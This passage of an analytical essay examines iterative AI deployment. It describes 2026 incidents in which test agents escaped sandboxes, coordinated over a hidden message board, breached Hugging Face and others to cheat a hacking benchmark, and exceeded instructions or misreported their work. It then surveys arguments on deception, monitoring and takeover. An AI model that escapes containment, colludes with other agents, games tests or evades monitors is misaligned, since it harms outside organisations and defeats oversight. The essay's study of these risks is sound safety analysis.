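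The analogy with products has another weakness. When GPT-4o began to flatter people, its users provided evidence of the problem within days, but a framework for preventing catastrophes has no comparable supply of ordinary failures to learn from. A company also notices the drawbacks of a strict rule long before those of a lax one. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence if companies report them and use them to evaluate their rules.

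Karnofsky also suggests laws that would require companies to publish their safety practices and submit to outside audits, but would leave most of the details to the companies. A law that bound every competitor would weaken the main argument for the exceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted. Such a law would also be harder to improve by trial and error, because each amendment would need a new political agreement.

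## AI agents in 2026: failures during testing

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumes that a company can test a model in private, let a few people use it and widen access as it learns. But an agent can do harm during the private test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

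### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's best example of trial and error working for agents is a research model it designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company allowed its own staff limited, monitored use of the model. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

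In one test, OpenAI told the model to share its results only inside the company. The test was based on a public contest in training small language models, and the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on posting, but this one kept trying for an hour and succeeded. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one produced by an Anthropic model. The leak seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it.

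OpenAI's existing tests had missed failures of this kind. Many safeguards check one action at a time, and each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. Before restoring limited access, it also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

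OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Some of the missed actions did little harm partly because they failed, such as the model's attempts to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI did not explain what would have happened if those attempts had succeeded, which makes the severity ratings less informative.

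OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The argument holds up well for this model, because OpenAI noticed the failures, found at least some of their causes and made corrections before giving more people access.

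But the rest of OpenAI had not learned this lesson. The company published its account on 20 July, the same day its investigators worked out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied on sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past this isolation, exchanged messages and began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

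Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the same title, the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Nearly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

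The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from that group. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. But they reasoned that the scoring program would also check whether they had solved the task properly, and they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program had no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

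OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Complex attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the training rewarded some of them. In 2025, a reward signal based on users' approval similarly led GPT-4o to flatter people.

Communication made the agents much more dangerous. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents, working alone, has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is

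1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

On average, only about one agent gets out if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, the first to succeed can tell all the others. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. This did not protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of others carried on.

OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. In the example, a 100-fold reduction would cut the chance of at least one escape from 70% to about 1.2% for a single test, but over 100 such tests the chance would again be 70%.

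### Who was harmed, and who noticed

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and login credentials. An agent also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company. Neither company had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Other agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

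The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, told law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later, over activity on OpenAI's own systems. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement may help with the criminal complaint, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

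OpenAI's own systems and staff had given it earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of unauthorised internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

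As at the Davis-Besse reactor, people saw a near miss and studied part of it, but what they learned did not reach those who could have prevented the accident. The July repair also dealt only with particular weaknesses, and the agents still tended to look for new ones.

OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later replayed the attack with its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

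The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would work against a new attack, because OpenAI had used this one to improve them. Even so, it suggests that OpenAI's main mistake was where it applied its safeguards. It protected its products and the training runs it considered riskiest, and gave much less protection to a test that encouraged agents to hack.

### Incidents at other companies

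On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Misconfiguration is a simpler failure than an escape from a working sandbox, but the effect on the breached organisations is the same.

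METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says show a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

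The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These counts measure different things, so they should not be added together. Some of the activity may have done no damage. The figure of more than 100 is worrying because it came out of a review that OpenAI began after the July attack, and many of those organisations may not have known that anything had happened.

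### Pauses and withheld models

In response, OpenAI paused work several times. Most of the pauses were in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and which OpenAI also used for GPT-4o. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later *Path to Astra* and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it did next |
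| --- | --- | --- |
| After 20 July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | Restarted them one at a time under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Internal work on its new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules | Moved the work to more secure systems, starting with safety research |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run | Restarted the largest run on 28 August |
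| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned further training from the same base model |

OpenAI had accepted in principle that a model can be dangerous before release. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company does not plan to deploy it. But the first model OpenAI placed at that level for hacking was Astra, in September 2026, so the requirement did not apply to the weaker model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The threshold was based on the worst a model could do, which made it too high to prevent the smaller harm that occurred.

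OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Choosing users carefully is a good defence against misuse, since a trusted security researcher is unlikely to attack a hospital. It protects much less against an agent that goes beyond its instructions, because that can happen to a trusted user too. OpenAI therefore also required a test of Astra's behaviour before wider use inside the company.

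On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July the agents had been able to reach the internet for 11 days before OpenAI's alarm. The company had got much better at noticing such failures, but its barriers had failed again after weeks of work to strengthen them.

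TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The company paused training for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November it announced a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system also stops the models if the system itself breaks down. This is a sensible design because a fault then interrupts research instead of removing the protection.

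OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its behaviour had worsened, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

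After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a launch, and it kept that promise by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz welcomes the decision and points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so users lost little when OpenAI skipped a version. Withholding the model protects the public from it, but OpenAI still has to train and test its successors safely.

### Safety cases before training

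On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, the kind of written argument that Waymo prepares before each software release. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would write it earlier, while they are still training the model.

The argument has to cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

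1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a new weakness that could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

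A safety case partly addresses Miles Brundage's worry about the burden of proof, because it requires the people who want to continue to explain why continuing is safe. The dissenting report might also have helped in July, because its author would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing in May.

Safety cases for AI models are weak on evidence because developers have nothing like nuclear engineers' records of component failures for abilities that a model has only just acquired. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

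Agents also make it harder to rely on several layers of protection, because an agent trying to escape its sandbox can attack the monitor too. METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A safety case that treated the sandbox and the monitor as independent would have been too optimistic.

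The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning and left out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The attack on Hugging Face, however, had happened during an evaluation. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release.

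OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and says that the pauses seriously delayed its research. These precautions may not last unless OpenAI's competitors adopt them too.

### Outside assessors

OpenAI writes, reviews and approves its own safety cases, so it is important that outsiders be able to check them. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

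Critics say this falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

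The limits on conversation matter because of how OpenAI missed the warnings before July. One team knew about the message board, but the leaders of the security response did not. An outsider who could talk freely to both might have made the connection, but would have been much less likely to do so from documents that OpenAI had selected.

The agreement gives Apollo some independence. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but still considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they reported in October that affected its production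 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### When a test is already a deployment

These failures were arguably bounded. The July attack exposed a limited amount of private data, Hugging Face contained it, and OpenAI published a detailed account within six weeks. The response also helped people outside the company. While testing OpenAI's new defences, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions.

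But the harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for answers to test questions. An agent with a more destructive aim could have done far more damage with the same access. The agents also wrote down their plans where a monitor could have read them, and an agent that did not do this would be harder to catch.

OpenAI recognises this second danger. Under its guidelines, the programs that score a model in training should not see its reasoning, because a model that loses points for admitting that it cheated might learn to cheat without admitting it. If a later model learned this anyway, the monitors' good results from September would be weak evidence that they would work well on that model.

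OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but adds that it "might be the last one we get". That prediction depends on whether a more capable model could escape human control for good. The attack alone cannot establish that, because the agents failed to keep their access.

The attack shows that a test can put strangers at risk. The risk to the public from a chatbot mostly begins at release, but the risk from an agent that can use tools begins with the first run in which a failed barrier would let it reach other people's systems. For safety purposes, that run is a deployment, even if the developer considers it research.

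OpenAI wrongly believed that its sandboxes kept its tests separate from the outside world, as the empty sea keeps SpaceX's test rockets away from people. After a Starship mishap that threatens the public, SpaceX needs the FAA's agreement to fly again, whereas OpenAI decided for itself that its hacking tests could resume in July and training in October.

Developers should keep running dangerous tests, because a developer that never measures a model's hacking ability may first learn about it when a customer uses the model in an attack. They should contain these tests more strictly than ordinary use and have monitors running before the first attempt. They can also build up to a dangerous test in stages. OpenAI now asks teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research systems, and it repairs the weaknesses they find before training continues. However, each new model may be better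 at breaking out than the models that tested the barriers.

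## Superintelligence: the argument that there is only one attempt

OpenAI could improve its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, but a superintelligence might kill everyone or permanently take control before anyone could correct it. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, and no company has built one yet. Its developers would have to solve alignment, which means giving the system aims that are safe for people.

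### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has warned of this danger for about two decades. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. The argument at its centre has four steps:

1. At some level of ability, an AI system could defeat humanity if it tried. It might, for example, get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself.
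2. Developers can safely study weaker systems, which could not defeat humanity even if they tried.
3. What the developers learn then has to work on the first system that could. This system differs from the earlier ones in exactly the respect that made them safe to study.
4. If it doesn't work, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

The third step is the least obvious. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares it to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars. Lending a candidate ten dollars is a poor test, because a clever thief would return it and wait for a chance to steal the billion.

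Yudkowsky expects that people would solve alignment within a century if they could go back four years after every disaster and try again. In 2022 he said he would accept a powerful, useful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he rejected building only weak systems, because he expected about five other groups to reach the dangerous level within two years of the leading group.

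He also expected some problems to stay hidden until it was too late. One is deception, in which a system behaves well only to fool its developers. If about half of alignment problems naturally appear after deception does, developers will first encounter those problems when they can no longer trust what they see.

The 2026 essay focuses on the fourth step. Some people have proposed ways to make failure recoverable, such as having several superintelligences restrain one another. Yudkowsky replies that if such a scheme fails, there is still no second attempt. NASA similarly lost its chance to fix Viking 1 when a software correction disabled the link for sending further corrections.

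He also warns against confusing a project with its parts. A new shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it usually gets no second chance once its money runs out. Similarly, AI developers will train and test many models, but all that work could still amount to a single attempt at surviving superintelligence.

### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's main example of learning too little is the Maginot Line, a hugely expensive chain of border forts that France began building in 1929, drawing on the lessons of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give the French time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France fell the following month.

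France had learned a good deal from the previous war. The invasion was also gradual, since German units crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between one crossing and the next. Yudkowsky adds that French commanders had ignored war games in which the Germans came through the Ardennes.

Commenters on the essay disputed the history. One argued that the Maginot Line succeeded in its purpose of pushing the fighting into Belgium, and that France lost because its field army lost the decisive battle there. If that is right, France still had no second attempt, but the example is weaker evidence that it learned the wrong lesson from its fortifications.

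Another commenter made the more important objection that Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion, and it succeeded. Having one attempt makes failure more serious, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. Apollo 11, for example, succeeded on the first attempt at a crewed Moon landing.

The example also understates the danger in one respect. France regained its independence because other countries kept fighting. Humanity would have no allies to rescue it if it lost control to an AI system.

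Yudkowsky therefore needs a second claim, that developers will not learn enough from weaker systems. He says of Mars Observer that humanity "had not learned enough" from earlier probes, although NASA knew the relevant physics extremely well. Developers understand far less about what happens inside an AI model. He also thinks the change from a weak AI system to a superintelligence is much bigger than that from a vacuum chamber to space. Both comparisons seem right, but neither measures how much developers could learn.

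### Wentworth's three ways to fail

Trial and error could fail even if AI improves slowly. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth mentions deception and sudden leaps in ability, but he focuses on three simpler problems.

Developers may hide a fault when they think they are removing it. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards behaviour that people rate highly, which is how GPT-4o learned to flatter its users. Wentworth gives the example of a robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it seemed to a human observer to be grasping the ball. More training of this kind can remove the mistakes people notice without removing the others.

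A commenter objected that the same training also corrects real faults, so it could make the difference between success and failure. Wentworth replied that companies will correct visible faults anyway because customers complain about them. Extra research on the method would then matter only if alignment were slightly too hard for ordinary engineering, which he considers unlikely. His reply depends on how difficult alignment is, which neither of them had a way to measure.

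Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. The lord has no reason to expect gunpowder. If one AI adviser tells him the powder will explode and another tells him the ritual lets people see distant places, he knows too little to judge between them. He could follow the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

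A developer who asks an AI system which dangers to check for could be in the same position. In the comments, Wentworth adds that acting on malicious advice even once might leave the developer permanently unable to correct mistakes.

The last problem, which Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that people can't measure some of the things they want. A campaigner can use trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the vote gives a clear result. Trial and error is much less useful for working out whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police can reduce reported crime by discouraging reports instead of preventing crime. AI systems that pursue such measures very effectively could gradually make human judgement irrelevant, without any single moment that people would recognise as the decisive failure.

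Wentworth thinks it almost certain that trial and error will not be enough to align highly capable AI. His examples show how trial and error could fail, but they don't justify that much confidence. As a commenter pointed out, Christiano considers the measurement problem far less likely to be fatal than Wentworth does.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano helped to develop the training method that Wentworth criticises. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also from 2022, he accepts much of Yudkowsky's case, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that developers can still learn from earlier experiments and failures, and says that Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical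 try with being unable to learn beforehand.

He gives several reasons to expect useful lessons:

- Researchers can already create small-scale alignment failures and study them.
- Developers keep training their models as ability increases, so a safeguard never has to survive one huge leap from a weak system to a strong one.
- Training rewards impressive results, so it works against a model that hides what it can do. Before any model could design a catastrophic technology, earlier ones would have designed something slightly less impressive.
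- AI systems will probably help with alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and people usually find it much easier to check a solution than to invent one.

Christiano also responds to the point about problems that appear only after deception. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance and, once they solve it, go on to study the later problems. If they don't solve it, they lose regardless of what those problems are. This is a good answer as long as they solve deception early enough to have time for the rest.

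Wentworth's medieval lord is a counterexample to Christiano's claim about checking, since the lord could not easily check what his advisers told him. Christiano is probably right about most research, where an experiment can show whether a proposed method works. His claim is less convincing when the method is supposed to control a system that nobody can safely test.

Christiano concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded petrol did not stop its sale, which suggests that institutional failure alone can cause great harm.

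He also concedes that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within a few years, or even months. He thinks no current plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of trial and error, so his hopes depend on fitting many corrections into a short period. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is mostly critical of his list but credits it with touching on most of the key points of contention.

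### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is technically a critical try, because the bottle might contain deadly poison. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. To show that AI is different, Yudkowsky has to show that failure is reasonably likely as well as irreversible.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People may be safe before that point because the systems are too weak, but after it human safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He describes four kinds of advantage, which differ in how many AI agents have to act and whether they have to cooperate.

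| Kind of advantage | What would defeat humanity | Prospects for avoiding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Best, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try together and are able to coordinate | Harder, but limiting their communication would help |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, even without coordinating | Hardest, because limiting communication isn't enough |
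| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each case |

Carlsmith's most practical recommendation is to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world. But a common way to restrain one powerful system is to use others, such as a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and the two could overpower people if they joined forces. He suggests relying more on tools that are not agents and on technology that people can check for themselves. Restricting communication between AI systems also looks more urgent since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used a message board to share what they found.

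Correlated behavior can be dangerous even when agents never communicate. Suppose that a takeover requires five agents to seek power in the same week, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. If they are copies of one model and react to an event such as a war in the same way, the chance could be close to 1%.

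Yudkowsky expects that several superintelligences would bargain with one another and leave humanity out. If he is right, preventing a unilateral advantage would not be enough. Carlsmith also thinks coordination among highly superintelligent agents would be hard to prevent, but he thinks preventing coordination among systems only somewhat more capable than people could protect people from them.

### Bowman's bumpers

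In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), the researcher Sam Bowman proposes a way to find alignment failures while developers can still correct them. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He has in mind models about as capable as human experts, and the process works like this:

1. Developers train a model and try to align it with existing methods.
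2. They look for signs of misalignment in several ways, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause.
4. They return to an earlier stage of training, change the method and train the model again.
5. When they find no more warning signs, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

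Bowman hopes that this process will end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that passes will very probably be aligned. He thinks half a dozen good checks would be enough for models at this level. As an early example, he describes how Anthropic found a version of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks and partly fixed the problem by adjusting its training.

The number of rounds matters because each one gives a bad model another chance to slip through. Suppose that every training attempt has probability m of producing a misaligned model, and that the checks catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. A misaligned model then passes with probability 0.1m, and a good one appears with probability 1 − m. Among models that pass, the share that is misaligned is

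0.1m / (0.1m + 1 − m)

| Chance that each attempt is misaligned | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91% |

The same checks can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how good the training is. Needing many attempts is itself a bad sign. The calculation assumes that developers learn nothing between attempts. In practice, m falls with each round if they correct the real cause, but if they only teach the model to pass, the checks catch fewer bad models, which is Wentworth's first problem.

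Anthropic acknowledges this risk. Bowman thinks developers with excellent versions of all the proposed checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without making the checks much less effective, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds might be too many. He also recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models to try to get past the checks. If these models succeed, developers learn that the checks are too weak, but if they fail, another kind of misaligned model might still get through.

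Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence that detection works than it seems, because it would leave out any case that nobody had caught.

He expects the approach to start failing with systems that reason much better than people. He hopes that by then aligned models of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research. Trusting them with that work could itself be a critical try, because a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to align its successor.

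### Which lessons would carry over

The discussion under Yudkowsky's essay narrowed the disagreement, although much of it was about whether his critics had misrepresented him. One defender said that Yudkowsky had always asked whether developers would learn enough, and that his critics kept answering that they would learn something. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whom the defenders had quoted as one of those critics, then restated his view, agreeing that there would be critical tries but arguing that work on weaker systems could substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe. He said that how much it helped would depend on the time available, how well people used it and how closely the weaker systems resembled the stronger ones.

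Another commenter concluded that the two sides disagree about how much experience with earlier AI systems will transfer to superintelligence, and that the essay's arguments cannot settle this. That seems fair to both sides. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful engineers can learn a lot and still fail, and Marks offers no measurement showing that AI developers will do better.

Some kinds of lesson seem more likely to transfer than others.

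| What developers might learn from weaker systems | Would it hold for a much stronger one? |
| --- | --- |
| Warnings have to reach the people who can stop a test | Probably, because this concerns the company more than the model |
| A particular reward teaches models to cheat | Probably, if developers keep using similar training methods |
| A sandbox keeps models off the internet | Only until a model can find a weakness the others missed |
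| Models don't try to take over | Perhaps not, because the earlier models had no realistic chance to succeed |

The last lesson is the most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. The zero-failure formula works only if each attempt resembles the one that matters. Ten thousand models that could not have taken over provide no direct evidence of how often models capable of a takeover would attempt one.

Taking small steps does not automatically solve this problem. One commenter gives the example of a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere at full power. Testing it at a tenth of that power, and then at a fifth, helps only if there is reason to think the smaller explosions would reveal the danger. An accurate theory of how the air heats up could provide that reason. Christiano's argument for gradual training similarly needs a reason to believe that motives that become dangerous in a strong model would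 leave detectable signs in a weaker one.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, treats both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. If ten identical space capsules have returned safely, the next flight is hardly a first attempt. But a new AI model may differ from the last in its design and training, and its views may also change after it works for a long time with many copies of itself. Developers could make a decisive attempt less of a first by testing a very similar model in very realistic conditions, and less critical by adding safeguards that still work if the model is misaligned.

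On this view, the decisive attempt could be the last in a long series, and "last try" might describe it better than "first try". A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly argues that a sudden leap in ability leaves no attempts before the decisive one, while gradual progress leaves a limited number. The problem also changes with each attempt, because the system is more capable each time.

There may be several critical tries instead of one. Kokotajlo expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so an aligned model could still produce a misaligned successor. If a single critical try has a two-thirds chance of success, the chance that two independent tries both succeed is (2/3)², or about 44%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race ahead on their current plans. These figures are his judgement, and he says he has no good way to calculate them.

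### What deception would do to the evidence

A rocket behaves in a test as it does in flight if engineers reproduce the physical conditions, but an AI system might behave differently because it recognises the test. Suppose developers initially think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model never misbehaves, while a misaligned one misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and never in those it does. The model then passes 20 independent tests. The probability that it is misaligned falls to about 1% if a misaligned model would have recognised none of the tests, but stays at 50% if it would have recognised all of them.

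| How often a misaligned model recognises a test | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 90% of the time | 67% | 40% |
| Always | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, developers can compensate by testing more. After 200 clean tests, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.7%. In the third row, no number of these tests helps, because aligned and misaligned models produce the same results.

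Deception therefore makes the argument much stronger, but only if it works nearly every time. Christiano and Bowman hope to catch deception in models that are still bad at it. Studying a model's internal workings could also help, because that evidence doesn't depend on the model's behavior. One commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* hoped such evidence could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replied that a company that found a problem might continue anyway, fearing that a competitor would catch up.

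If a deceptive system tries to take over too early, it reveals itself and people can study what it did. Several commenters asked whether the AI would therefore also have only one try. It could have more, because a system that fails without anyone noticing can try again, and so can a later model. Humanity would have no further attempts after one successful takeover.

Failed takeover attempts might not teach people the right lesson either. One commenter worried that companies would treat them as security problems and fix the weakness the AI had used without changing its motives. OpenAI's repairs before the July attack followed this pattern, although its agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over the world.

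### Whether correction can keep pace

One commenter suggested comparing how fast a system goes wrong with how fast people can correct it, instead of arguing over what counts as one shot. France misjudged both speeds in 1940. Mars Observer's leak was slow enough to deal with, but nobody knew about it.

Suppose developers need eight weeks to find the cause of a failure, retrain the model and test it again. If a new generation of AI arrives once a year, they can do this six times per generation. If AI systems do most of the research and a new generation arrives every two months, the developers can do it only once. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research too, which would shorten the eight weeks. But some delays may be hard to shorten, such as waiting for a rare failure to appear in real use.

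Developers can also slow the arrival of the next generation, if they are willing. In several role-playing exercises that Kokotajlo describes, AI systems told chief executives that they could not reliably align their successors, and the executives ordered them to continue because of competition. The exercises show what the participants expected companies to do, which may differ from what companies would do. Kokotajlo thinks that a company on the brink of superintelligence might pause for a month but not for a year. The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 lasted days or weeks.

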